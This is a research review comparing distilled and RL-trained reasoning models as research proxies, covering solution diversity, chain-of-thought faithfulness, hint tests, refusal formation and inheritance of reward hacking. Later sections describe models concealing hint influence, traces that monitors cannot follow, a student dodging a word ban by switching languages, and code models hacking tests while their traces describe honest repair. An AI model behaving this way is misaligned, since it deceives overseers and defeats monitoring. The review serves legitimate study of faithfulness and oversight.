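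Kim and colleagues found another sign that RL does more than repeat what the base model can do. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on its own correct answers raised accuracy on new problems only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Fine-tuning it instead on correct answers from its RL-trained version, a small Oat-Zero model, raised accuracy to 74.2%, close to the RL-trained model's 74.8%. Kim and colleagues conclude that RL produced good responses that were absent from the base model's output. The experiment used at most eight of the base model's correct answers per problem, so it doesn't rule out that the base model could produce such responses rarely. But it shows that RL changed the quality of the solutions as well as how often they were correct.

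This is also a small version of the experiment that could separate the effect of imitation from that of the choice of teacher, because the student and teacher both started from the same base model. Imitation reproduced the RL-trained model's accuracy, but it would take further tests to show whether it also reproduced the range of problems that model can solve or its internal workings.

### Why R1's students gain reach

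A teacher's trace demonstrates problem-solving habits, such as checking a result or trying another method, but it may also contain facts and techniques the student lacks. Kim and colleagues tried to separate the two. They sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to each of 7,500 training problems and discarded every problem it never solved. For each remaining problem, they collected up to four correct traces from QwQ-32B, then fine-tuned the base model on these traces. They call the result a reasoning-only model because the base model could already solve every problem used for fine-tuning.

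The reasoning-only model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 68%, against 60% for the base, but the base overtook it as the number of samples per problem (*k*) grew. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which started from the same base, stayed ahead of it throughout. Its pass@256 on AIME 2025 was 70.0% (21 problems), against 56.7% (17 problems) for the base, which did no better with 512 samples.

The reasoning-only model also learned by imitation but did not gain reach, so the gain from R1's traces must depend on their content or number. Kim and colleagues attribute it to new knowledge, which fits the example of the one-in-a-million strategy.

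However, the two distilled models differ in more than knowledge. The reasoning-only model trained on at most 30,000 traces, compared with about 800,000 for DeepSeek's student, and the two had different teachers. DeepSeek's questions may also have been harder, which would have given its student more examples of long searches. The filter also doesn't guarantee that QwQ-32B taught nothing new, because it could have used an unfamiliar theorem on a problem that the base model could solve another way. A fairer test would train two students on equal numbers of traces from the same teacher, one on problems the base model can solve and the other on problems it can't.

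Kim and colleagues also report that both RL and reasoning-only distillation improve performance on easier problems at the expense of the hardest ones. Their explanation is that GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all wrong, so easier questions determine the updates, which can make the rare correct answers to hard questions even rarer. They looked at 18 MATH-500 problems that the base model solved between one and four times in 256 attempts. Three of these had no correct answers after RL, seven had none after reasoning-only distillation, and two had none with DeepSeek's student model.

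Chance explains part of this. If the 18 problems were evenly spread between one and four successes and the model hadn't changed, a fresh set of 256 attempts would leave two or three problems with none. The three problems lost after RL are weak evidence that it harmed performance on hard problems, while the seven lost after reasoning-only distillation are harder to attribute to chance. Reach on the whole benchmark barely changed under RL, from 97.2% to 97.0%, but the base model could already solve almost every problem, which left little room for improvement.

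"Distilled" is therefore too broad a description for choosing a proxy. A student that learned from a much stronger teacher may solve problems in ways that RL would never have taught its base model, while a student trained only on problems its base model could already solve may have a range of solutions much closer to that of an RL-trained model.

### Counting different solutions

Reach doesn't show how varied the solutions are, because a model could solve every problem by one method. Matsutani and colleagues therefore compared whole responses. They used sets of four models at each of three sizes:

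| Size | Base | RL from base | Distilled | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Oat-Zero | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B |
| 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AceReason-Nemotron-7B |
| 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | SimpleRL-Zoo | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | AceReason-Nemotron-14B |

The models in each row share a base and a size, but not training questions, so the comparison is only partly matched.

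For each problem, the researchers sampled 256 responses from each model and separated the correct ones from the incorrect ones. Within each group, they scored every pair of responses by how many short runs of characters the two shared. They then clustered similar responses and counted each cluster as one distinct trajectory.

RL sharply reduced the number of incorrect trajectories, whether it started from a base model or a distilled one. It also reduced the number of correct ones. Distillation increased the number of correct trajectories but kept many incorrect ones. Matsutani and colleagues think SFT followed by RL succeeds because SFT adds correct trajectories and RL then removes incorrect ones.

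The number of clusters depends partly on accuracy. A model with ten correct responses can have at most ten correct clusters, so some of the increase after distillation would occur even if the responses were no more varied. RL-trained models give fewer wrong responses, so a fall in incorrect clusters is expected too. But the fall in *correct* clusters after RL is good evidence that RL makes successful solutions more alike, because it happened while the number of correct responses was rising.

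Character overlap is only a rough measure of how similar two responses' reasoning is, though. Two responses can use the same method in different words, and long, conversational traces can vary in wording in many more ways. Some of the distilled models' apparent variety could therefore be in wording rather than method.

### Graphs of reasoning steps

Matsutani and colleagues also looked at individual sentences. They converted each sentence into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, then grouped the sentences from all four models into 2,000 clusters. They made each cluster a node in a graph and linked two nodes if a response moved from a sentence in one cluster to a sentence in the other. One node might be restating the equation, for example, and another checking the result.

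They ranked each model's nodes by how often its responses visited them. The frequencies fell roughly exponentially with rank:

$$X(R) \propto 10^{-\beta R}$$

Here *R* is the rank, and β is the decay rate. A high β means that the reasoning is concentrated in a few kinds of step. RL raised β to about 2.5 times the base model's, while SFT cut it to about a third. The same pattern held for the number of links at each node and for how often a node lay on the shortest path between two others.

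Suppose a base model's frequencies fall tenfold every 300 ranks. Its 100 most common steps then account for about 54% of all visits. That share would rise to 85% in an RL-trained model whose frequencies fall 2.5 times as fast, and drop to 23% in a distilled model whose frequencies fall a third as fast.

Small patterns in the graphs changed similarly under both methods. Among groups of four linked nodes, loops became more common after both RL and SFT, which the researchers connect to backtracking and checking. At a larger scale, the RL-trained models' graphs centred on a few hubs, while the distilled models' graphs had many connections throughout. Models distilled and then trained with RL shared the distilled models' broad connectivity, much as QwQ-32B had resembled the distilled models in Venhoff and colleagues' steering experiments.

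Results from HumanEval, a programming benchmark, agreed with those from mathematics. So did a test with new 1.5-billion-parameter students trained on a small public dataset with one response per problem. But the length and style of the responses could affect the graphs. A long trace has more chances to visit unusual nodes, and a conversational aside can become a node even if it contains no reasoning. Comparing graphs built from equal numbers of sentences, with stock phrases removed, would show how much of the difference remains.

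### Nine hundred traces and a list of banned words

The same contrast appears in the words models use. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on R1's responses to 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. They used one response per problem, including the roughly 15% that were wrong. They compared the distilled model with three models trained by RL from the same base: DAPO-32B, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and the 32-billion-parameter SimpleRL-Zoo model.

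| Benchmark | Base (%) | SimpleRL-Zoo (%) | Open-Reasoner-Zero (%) | DAPO (%) | Distilled (%) | Distilled, words blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 27.3 | 41.9 | 50.6 | 61.2 | 50.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 20.9 | 13.8 | 34.6 | 26.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.9 | 48.4 | 57.7 | 48.7 | 60.0 | 56.0 |
| MATH-500 | 70.1 | 89.2 | 90.7 | 68.0 | 93.8 | 91.7 |

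HMMT is another school mathematics competition. The student beat all three RL-trained models on every benchmark, and training on just 100 traces was enough to beat them on AIME 2025. The student's pass@8 on that test was 74.7%, against 27.9% for the base and 53.4% for the best RL-trained model. But eight attempts are too few to measure reach, so the result doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues' finding. The training set also included very hard problems, so it wasn't limited to ones the base could already solve.

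The choice of teacher strongly affected the student's score. A student trained on GPT-4o's responses scored 12.5% on AIME 2024, below the base model, while one trained on QwQ-32B's responses scored 66.7%. Imitating a teacher therefore does not guarantee improvement, and the benefit comes from the content of the teacher's responses.

On AIME 2024, the distilled student often wrote "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", as R1 does. DAPO's responses almost never used these words and resembled the base model's orderly step-by-step solutions. The other RL-trained models followed a similar pattern. Length can't fully explain the difference, since DAPO's responses averaged 7,916 tokens and the student's 13,975. But R1-Zero learned to write "wait" through RL from a much larger base, so not all RL-trained models lack such words. Hu, Lu and colleagues suggest that larger base models may already reflect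 in this way often enough for RL to reinforce it.

They then stopped the student from writing 16 words and phrases, including "wait", "maybe", "alternatively", "but" and "however". The last column of the table gives the results. Scores fell, most of all on the competition problems, but remained far above the base and close to or above the best RL-trained model. (The size of the fall on AIME 2025 is uncertain, because the blocking results give the unrestricted student 52.9%, while the main results give it 50.0%.)

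*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, also reports GPT-4o's counts of two behaviours with and without the ban. On AIME 2024, the ban reduced attempts at a different approach from 7.9 to 4.4 per response, and signs that the model was monitoring its own reasoning from 7.6 to 4.6. In one example, the student got round the ban by switching to Chinese and writing the equivalent of "but wait".

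The student's habit of reconsidering is therefore more than a tendency to produce particular English words. The test is weaker evidence of how much those words contribute to the student's reasoning, because banning "but", "me" and "however" would make most writing awkward, and the researchers didn't ban equally common but neutral words for comparison. The count of behaviours is also uncertain. GPT-4o's instructions gave "wait, maybe my approach is wrong here" as an example of what to look for, so some of the apparent fall in monitoring could come from GPT-4o missing behaviour that the student expressed in other words.

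### Studying backtracking and exploration in a student

How often a distilled model backtracks mainly reflects its teacher's traces. A distilled student built on Qwen2.5-32B changed approach about eight times per AIME problem, while RL-trained models built on the same base did so much less. Researchers who want to know how common backtracking is in RL-trained models therefore have to count it in those models.

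Counting the words a student typically uses when it backtracks can also miss backtracking in other models. The base model's response about the town's residents backtracks repeatedly without using "wait" or "hmm". The model gets a negative number of residents, re-evaluates the problem, reaches an impossible equation and writes that it will try a different approach. This could mislead anyone who adds the backtracking vector from Ward and colleagues' experiment to an RL-trained model and counts "wait" to see whether it worked. Human readers or a judge with examples in several styles would give a fairer test.

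Bogdan and colleagues' method resamples parts of a trace and needs replacement sentences that differ in meaning from the original. If RL makes solutions more alike, an RL-trained model may produce fewer such replacements, particularly for sentences where the model chooses a plan. Researchers would then need more samples to measure a plan's influence as precisely as in a distilled model.

Distilled students are more promising for studying how a loop of doubt and checking works within a single trace than for studying how widely a model explores. Both kinds of training made local loops more common, but distillation followed by RL seems to preserve the student's broad connections between steps while removing many of its complete routes to an answer. A student could therefore help explain how a model trained with both methods recovers from a mistake, while still greatly overstating how many different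 approaches that model would try. The four 7-billion-parameter models that Matsutani and colleagues compared offer a practical way to check this, because they share a base and include models trained with RL both directly from that base and after distillation.

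## Whether written reasoning governs answers and refusals in the same way

Researchers often read a model's trace to learn why it gave its answer. This works only if the trace is *faithful*, meaning that the written reasoning matches the process that produced the answer. A model could instead settle on an answer as soon as it reads the question and then write steps that lead there, or follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it.

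If distilled and RL-trained models differ in faithfulness, a distilled model would be a poor proxy for studying how an RL-trained model's trace leads to its answer, even if their traces looked just alike. A tool that developers use to monitor a distilled model's traces for bad behaviour might then also miss such behaviour in an RL-trained model.

Researchers cannot directly observe whether a trace matches the process that produced the answer, so they test for consequences of a match. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) divides faithfulness into three properties. A trace is *sufficient* if a reader could work out the answer from the trace alone. It is *complete* if the prompt has no influence on the answer beyond what the trace contains. It is *necessary* if changing the trace would change the answer. A trace can have one property without the others. For example,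 a model that takes its answer from a hint and then writes a plausible argument for it may produce a trace that is sufficient but not necessary. Studies of distillation and RL have tested different properties, which explains part of their disagreement.

### Adding irrelevant numbers to the question

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) make the best-matched comparison in *Correlation or Causation*. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-3B on the same public set of mathematics questions, one by distillation and the other with GRPO. They tested both on MATH-500 and on an altered version in which GPT-4.1-mini had added one or two irrelevant numerical facts to each problem. For example, one problem gives a function *f* and asks for *f*(−2) + *f*(−1) + *f*(0). The altered version adds that *a* = 7 and *b* = −5, although neither letter appears in the function.

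The researchers measured the share of its accuracy that a model loses:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{accuracy on original} - \text{accuracy on altered}}{\text{accuracy on original}}$$

A model that falls from 60% to 45% has lost a quarter of its accuracy, so its score is 25%.

The distilled model scored higher than the GRPO model on the original problems but lower on the altered ones. Fu and colleagues conclude that distillation's gains come largely from spurious correlations, which are patterns that happen to accompany right answers in the training data but don't lead to them.

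RL after distillation reduced the problem. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with further GRPO training, scored higher than the original student on both versions of the test, with a smaller gap between them. But much of the dependence remained, and Fu and colleagues suggest that RL can only partly undo it. In a separate run, 2,000 steps of GRPO cut the loss for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 39% to about 17%. That model had not been trained on a reasoning model's traces, so the benefit of RL isn't specific to distilled models.

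The experiment is good evidence that the two methods produce different behaviour from the same base model and questions, but weaker evidence about faithfulness, because a model that uses −5 in its calculation and gets the wrong answer may have written down exactly what it did. To connect distraction with faithfulness, the researchers compared changes in Δ with changes in a separate measure of causal structure during GRPO training. The correlation was −0.68, but it is based on at most eight checkpoints, none from a distilled model, and its p-value of 0.065 is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

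### Replacing the reasoning with random text

The separate measure comes from experiments that alter text a model has written. Fu and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with random reasoning and checked whether accuracy fell. In another condition, they left the reasoning unchanged and added a suggestion to the prompt that a particular wrong answer was right. They call the pattern ideal when only the random reasoning has a statistically significant effect.

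R1 shows this pattern in three-digit multiplication. Its accuracy was 99.0% normally, 65.2% with random steps and 98.2% with the suggestion. The researchers tested each of these models on six tasks in mathematics and logic:

| Model | Reasoning training | Tasks with the ideal pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 3 of 6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distilled | 3 of 6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distilled | 3 of 6 |
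| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled | 3 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mixed recipe | 5 of 6 |
| QwQ-32B | Mixed recipe | 5 of 6 |

Fu and colleagues attribute the better results to RL and describe QwQ-32B as trained almost entirely with RLVR. But both top models also had imitation stages, so the table compares imitation alone with imitation plus RL.

The counts also don't show why the students missed the ideal pattern. Random reasoning significantly changed the answers of both distilled Qwen models on all six tasks, as it did for R1, and those of QwQ-32B on five. The students missed the pattern mainly because the suggestion affected them too, though often only slightly. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the suggestion's three significant effects were between 2% and 6% of the largest possible effect. On average, the suggestion had a smaller effect on this student (2.5%) than on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (5.3%),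 which has the same base. These results are more encouraging than the table suggests for a researcher who wants to know whether a student's answers depend on its written reasoning.

Reasoning models produce a long trace and then a short explanation for the user, and each was randomised separately. Randomising R1's trace while leaving its explanation in place had no significant effect on any task. In multiplication, for example, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 98.8%. The trace may still have mattered by shaping the explanation, but R1's good result in the table applies to the explanation. Both distilled Qwen models and QwQ-32B were directly sensitive to changes in the trace on most tasks, so QwQ-32B behaved more like the distilled models than like R1 in this respect.

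GRPO raised the number of ideal patterns for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from one to four, but it did not make the model rely more on its written reasoning. The average effect of randomising the steps fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7%. The improvement came from greater resistance to the suggestion, whose average effect fell from 7.5% to 5.5%.

### Removing one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026) make a much stronger claim for RL in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. They asked 16 models to reason step by step, then removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time and asked for the answer again. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer. They also gave the model each sentence alone, and sufficiency is the share that were enough to recover the answer. They report that only RL-trained models reason faithfully, with high necessity and low sufficiency, and that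 other models' steps are mostly decorative.

The grouping doesn't support this conclusion. These are some of the results on film-review sentiment and grade-school mathematics:

| Model | Group in the paper | Necessity, sentiment (%) | Necessity, mathematics (%) | Sufficiency, sentiment (%) | Sufficiency, mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | RL-trained | 88.3 | 87.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
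| "DeepSeek-R1-32B" | RL-trained | 39.8 | 91.3 | 44.3 | 5.7 |
| "DeepSeek-R1-70B" | RL-trained | 35.6 | 92.5 | 40.0 | 6.7 |
| Grok-4 reasoning | Not RL-trained | 1.4 | 15.7 | 96.8 | 83.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not RL-trained | not tested | 53.7 | not tested | 35.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | General-purpose | 0.3 | 10.9 | 98.9 | 88.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | General-purpose | 37.1 | 28.4 | 60.7 | 70.5 |

According to the paper's methods section, the two DeepSeek models are R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which learned to reason by SFT alone. That leaves o4-mini as the only RL-trained model in its group. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that xAI hadn't disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode, and that they classified the model by its behaviour. This is circular, because they then use that behaviour as evidence about the effect of training. They give no reason for putting Gemini 2.5 Pro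 in the same group. They classify GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.5 as general-purpose models, but Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, lists both as trained with RL.

With the labels corrected, the distilled models have some of the highest necessity scores in the study, and at least one RL-trained model has some of the lowest. If the scores were reliable, they would be evidence against the idea that training models by imitation produces reasoning that doesn't affect their outputs.

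The scores may also be unreliable. In the sufficiency test for sentiment, the prompt contained the review and one sentence of reasoning, and only two answers were possible. Guessing would recover the original answer about half the time, but o4-mini recovered it 1.6% of the time. If its necessity score were right, o4-mini would also have switched to the opposite sentiment almost every time a single sentence was missing. More likely, many of its replies contained no answer the scoring program could read, and the program counted these as changed answers.

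The paper documents a similar error on another task, sorting news stories by topic. An early version of the program misread Claude Opus's answers and put the model's necessity at 73%. The corrected figure was 3.5%. Publishing how often each model gave an unreadable answer would show whether the same thing happened with o4-mini and the distilled models.

Basu and Chakraborty cite another 2026 study, in which RLVR reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. They propose rewarding models directly for steps that matter, which suggests that ordinary RL does not already make reasoning faithful.

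### When RL leaves the trace unused

More careful evidence against RL's supposed benefit comes from Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 tasks, including puzzles, geometry and matrix operations. To see when the model settled on its answer, they cut each trace off after every token and measured how probable the final answer was at that point. They define the causal importance of reasoning (CIR) as

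$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} JS(p_k, p_T)$$

Here *p*<sub>k</sub> is the probability of the final answer after *k* tokens of the trace, and *p*<sub>T</sub> is its probability after the whole trace. *JS* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. The score is close to zero if the model gives its answer a probability of 95% both before it writes anything and at the end, and high if the answer becomes likely only in the last few lines.

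Causal importance (CIR) fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. The model's accuracy could improve a good deal even as CIR fell. CIR tended to fall on tasks where accuracy rose by less than 50 points.

The likely reason is that the model didn't need to reason in writing. The researchers trained another copy to answer without a reasoning trace. It scored about five points higher than the first model on tasks where the first model's reasoning had ended up both unimportant and unclear, but 18 points lower on the other tasks. Rewarding right answers doesn't encourage a model to use a trace that doesn't help it, so some of these traces are unused because the tasks are easy to do without them. The same model might depend heavily on its trace for a hard competition problem.

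Imitating another model's reasoning before RL raised both CIR and accuracy. For eight tasks with scores near zero, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers, and then ran RL as before. CIR ended at about 0.05 without imitation, between about 0.18 and 0.28 after 2 or 8 traces, and at about 0.4 after 64 or 512. Accuracy rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with larger numbers of traces.

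This doesn't necessarily contradict Fu and colleagues' finding that distillation made a model of the same size worse, because the experiments test different things. One tests whether the model ignores irrelevant facts, and the other whether its answer depends on the trace. A model can rely on its trace completely and still fill it with irrelevant numbers. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues also didn't test a model trained by imitation alone, so their result favours a mixed recipe over RL alone but doesn't rank distillation against RL.

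Adding CIR to the reward also raised CIR, without any imitation, and final accuracy stayed about the same. Whether an RL-trained model uses its trace therefore depends on what developers reward, so knowing only that a model is RL-trained is not enough to predict it.

### Traces that outsiders can't follow

A trace can determine a model's answer and still be useless to a human monitor who can't follow it. R1-Zero's mixed-language traces are the best-known example of an RL-trained model's reasoning becoming harder to read. DeepSeek's filtering kept most of this out of the R1-Distill models, but distilled models can still do it, and one got around a ban on "wait" by switching to Chinese.

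RL can also make traces harder to follow without changing their language. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues deleted the final answer from each trace and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the original question and once without it. If GPT-4o-mini reached the same answer both times, they counted the trace as sufficient. Sufficiency fell during RL on 17 of the 40 tasks. When the model learned to manipulate matrices, for example, its accuracy rose while its traces shrank to general plans with no intermediate results.

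Imitation made a large difference here too. On the eight difficult tasks, sufficiency fell below 0.1 with RL alone but reached about 0.75 when the model had first trained on 512 of o3-mini's traces. o3-mini wrote those traces as if explaining each step to a student, so the model had a clear style to copy.

Students trained on edited or filtered traces are therefore likely to be easier to read than models trained with RL from base, and a monitor that does well on R1-Distill may do worse on RL-trained models. This is an inference, because these experiments didn't include a purely distilled model. One way to test it would be to remove the answers from traces produced by R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which share a base model, and give both sets to the same outside reader.

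### Hints that change the answer

Researchers use hint tests to find incomplete reasoning traces. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its trace mentions the hint.

Young ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly leaked answer key. The hints led the models to switch to the suggested answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models from 39.7% to 89.9%. They most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules and least often acknowledged a claim that they had previously given the suggested answer.

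None of the 12 models had been trained by distillation alone, so the test can't compare distilled models with RL-trained ones. It does show how much RL-trained models differ from each other. QwQ-32B acknowledged 56.3% of the hints that changed its answer, R1 74.8% and GPT-OSS-120B 84.9%. Young argues that training method predicts faithfulness better than size does. Size was a weak predictor, explaining only about 7% of the variation, but he didn't measure how much training method explained.

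The choice of judge also affects the measured rate. A second scoring method, which combined keyword searches with a panel of three language models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. Under this method, Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3% to 98.9%, and from seventh place to first. Young also cites an earlier test that put R1 at 39%. He thinks his higher figure may be due to more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Rates from separate studies are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

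Jia and colleagues tested two distilled models under the same conditions. On graduate-level science questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model did so 54.3% of the time. Neither model had an RL stage of its own. Qwen3-8B had a phase of on-policy distillation that the R1-Distill models lacked, but the two also differ in base model, teacher and data. Because two distilled models can differ by 35 points, it is risky to use either to represent distilled models in general, let alone RL-trained ones.

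The same comparison exposed a problem with tests of necessity. The researchers prevented each model from using its trace when answering and measured how much its predictions changed. Qwen3-8B's predictions changed less, even though it was the model that was more open about hints. A gradient-based measure, which estimates how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the trace, ranked the models in the expected order. A single necessity test is therefore not enough to establish that one model is more faithful than another.

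The results of hint tests also depend on which text researchers can see. Young found keywords referring to the hints in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Someone who sees only a closed system's final answers could easily conclude that it doesn't disclose influences that its trace mentions.

The most useful hint test for assessing these models as research proxies would give the same hints to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and QwQ-32B, which share a base model, and use the same judge for all three.

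### Where refusals take shape

Reasoning models may also use their traces to decide whether to refuse a harmful request. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied this in three distilled models (R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B) and in GPT-OSS-20B. They gathered 1,946 prompts from five public benchmarks, some clearly harmful and some borderline. Each model wrote five traces per prompt and five final responses per trace. An automatic evaluator scored every response from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

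They then compared how much the scores varied across all 25 responses to a prompt with how much they varied across the five responses that shared a trace. Suppose one trace always leads to refusal and another always to compliance. With equal numbers of responses from each, the standard deviation is 0.5 overall but zero within each trace, so the choice of trace accounts for all the variation.

Fixing the trace substantially reduced the variation in all four models. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003, so the outcome was almost certain once the trace was complete. In this broad sense, written reasoning governs refusals in both kinds of model, although the models refused many prompts regardless of what the trace contained.

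To find out when the decision forms, the researchers studied prompts for which different traces led to opposite outcomes, 32 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 32 for GPT-OSS-20B. Using a version of Bogdan and colleagues' resampling method, they kept progressively more of each trace and let the model write the rest ten times. In the distilled model, the outcome was mostly settled within the first few sentences, and often after the first. In GPT-OSS-20B, it became clear more gradually.

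The distilled model's first sentence could strongly affect whether it refused. One opening almost always led to refusal, while another with nearly the same meaning almost always led to compliance. The same openings had broadly similar effects on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has a different base model but learned from the same data. This suggests that both distilled models inherited an association between certain openings and refusal or compliance. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may teach the form of deliberation without its full function, and warn that safety findings from distilled models may not transfer.

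The comparison can't establish that RL causes the difference, because the models differ in other ways too. GPT-OSS-20B is more than twice as large as the other three, has a different architecture and is the only one with documented safety training of its own, through deliberative alignment. A model that has learned to compare requests with written rules may well take longer to reach a decision, however it was trained to do so.

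The 32 prompts for each model come from the small set on which that model was most inconsistent, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary refusals. GPT-OSS-20B refused so often that its inconsistent cases may be particularly close calls, which could make its decisions look more gradual.

Testing Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which had safety examples in its SFT data but no RL, would help separate the effects of safety training and RL. If its refusals also formed gradually, the safety data would be a better explanation than RL. The same test on R1 would show whether its refusals also depend on the first sentence. If they did, the students would be reasonable proxies for their teacher in this respect, and would have copied their shallow refusals from it.

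Earlier research found that a single direction in the activations largely controls refusal in ordinary chat models. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that such a direction also influences refusal in all four reasoning models, but less reliably, and that interfering with it did more damage to the models' general abilities. Because this was true of the three distilled models as well as GPT-OSS-20B, it is more likely to transfer than the finding about first sentences.

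### Safety after distillation

Yamaguchi and colleagues also cite 2026 research that found distillation can systematically weaken a model's safety training. This is a serious concern for people who use distilled models, but applying it to the R1-Distill series needs care because five of the six started from models with no safety tuning to lose. Comparing R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Meta's own chat version of Llama-3.1-8B would therefore measure the absence of Meta's safety training, not damage from distillation.

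R1-Distill-Llama-70B is the exception. Comparing it with its starting model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, would give a before-and-after measurement. But even a clear loss would not show that distillation is worse than RL. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite other research in which models trained to reason about harmless subjects such as mathematics went on to produce reasoning that led them to comply with harmful requests. Training the same starting model on the same mathematics questions with RL would show how much of the loss is specific to distillation.

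Distilled models also differ from one another. In the refusal experiments, Qwen3-8B refused more readily than the two R1-Distill models, much as GPT-OSS-20B did, even though Qwen3-8B had not been through RL itself and only its teacher had. A distilled model can evidently learn a strong tendency to refuse without receiving a reward for it.

### Can a student inherit reward hacking?

Reward hacking happens when a model earns its reward in a way the developers didn't intend. One of Jia and colleagues' training tasks was designed to allow it. A model receives faulty code and some tests, and it earns a reward if its corrected code passes them. It can repair the code or write a table of the expected outputs. In the worst case, it writes the table while its trace describes a search for the bug.

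The researchers report that standard RL can raise the reward while leaving such shortcuts largely unmentioned in the trace. They made the hacking more visible by changing how the model learns from each attempt. In one version, the part of the network that produces the answer has no direct access to the prompt during the training update, so it has to use the trace.

An R1-Distill model never received a reward, so its training did not encourage it to discover hacks. It could still have copied them from its teacher, and whether it did depends on how the developers filtered the teacher's traces. Suppose a teacher solves 50% of programming problems honestly, hacks the tests on 10% and fails the other 40%. If the developers keep every solution that passes the same tests, they remove the failures but keep all the hacks, whose share rises from 10% to 17% (10 of every 60 examples). Tests hidden from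 the teacher would catch most of these hacks, but reading the traces might miss them if the traces describe honest work.

DeepSeek filtered the R1-Distill data for correct answers and readable text. These criteria are sensible for teaching a student model to reason, but they aren't designed to detect correct answers reached dishonestly. It is unclear how much reward hacking, if any, the data contains.

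No published experiment seems to have directly compared reward hacking in an RL-trained model with reward hacking in students trained on its filtered traces. For now, students that have copied a hack look useful for studying how it appears in traces and activations. They would be poor proxies for studying how hacking begins, because that depends on a reward they never received. They would also be under less pressure to find a new exploit when the tests change, because, unlike a model still in RL training, they would not be rewarded for finding one.

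A direct comparison could start from Jia and colleagues' code-repair task. Researchers would train a model with RL until it hacked regularly, then build two sets from its solutions. One would contain every solution that passed the visible tests, and the other only those that also passed hidden tests. They would fine-tune fresh copies of the starting model on each set and test all the models on new problems. If the copies trained on the stricter set hacked no more often than the starting model, filtering would have removed the behaviour, and a study of such distilled models would miss reward hacking. If they still hacked more often, they would have picked up the tendency from solutions that weren't hacks.

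## Whether findings on one kind of model hold on the other

The most direct way to check a proxy is to test a finding from one kind of model on the other. Researchers can apply a tool built on one model, such as a classifier trained on its traces, to a second model, or they can repeat an experiment on the second model. Few have done either with distilled and RL-trained reasoning models, and the existing results are weaker evidence about the effects of training method than they first appear.

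### Moving a classifier between models

Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, built a classifier that predicts whether a trace ends in the right answer from the trace's structure alone. They used traces on GPQA questions from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and MiMo-7B-RL, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. The method has four steps:

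1. A program splits the trace into steps at marker words such as "therefore" and "wait".
2. A language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads the steps in pairs. It labels how the earlier step bears on the later one, for example as a premise, as background knowledge or as the same point repeated, and rates the strength of the link from 0 to 10.
3. The program merges repeated steps and turns the rest into a graph, with steps as nodes and relations as links.
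4. A small neural network reads the graph, without any of the text, and predicts whether the answer is right.

When tested on new traces from the same model it was trained on, the classifier was right 70.5% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter student, 65.4% for the larger student and 64.8% for MiMo. Predictions from trace length alone were right 65.9%, 57.6% and 61.4% of the time, so structure adds 3.4 to 7.8 percentage points.

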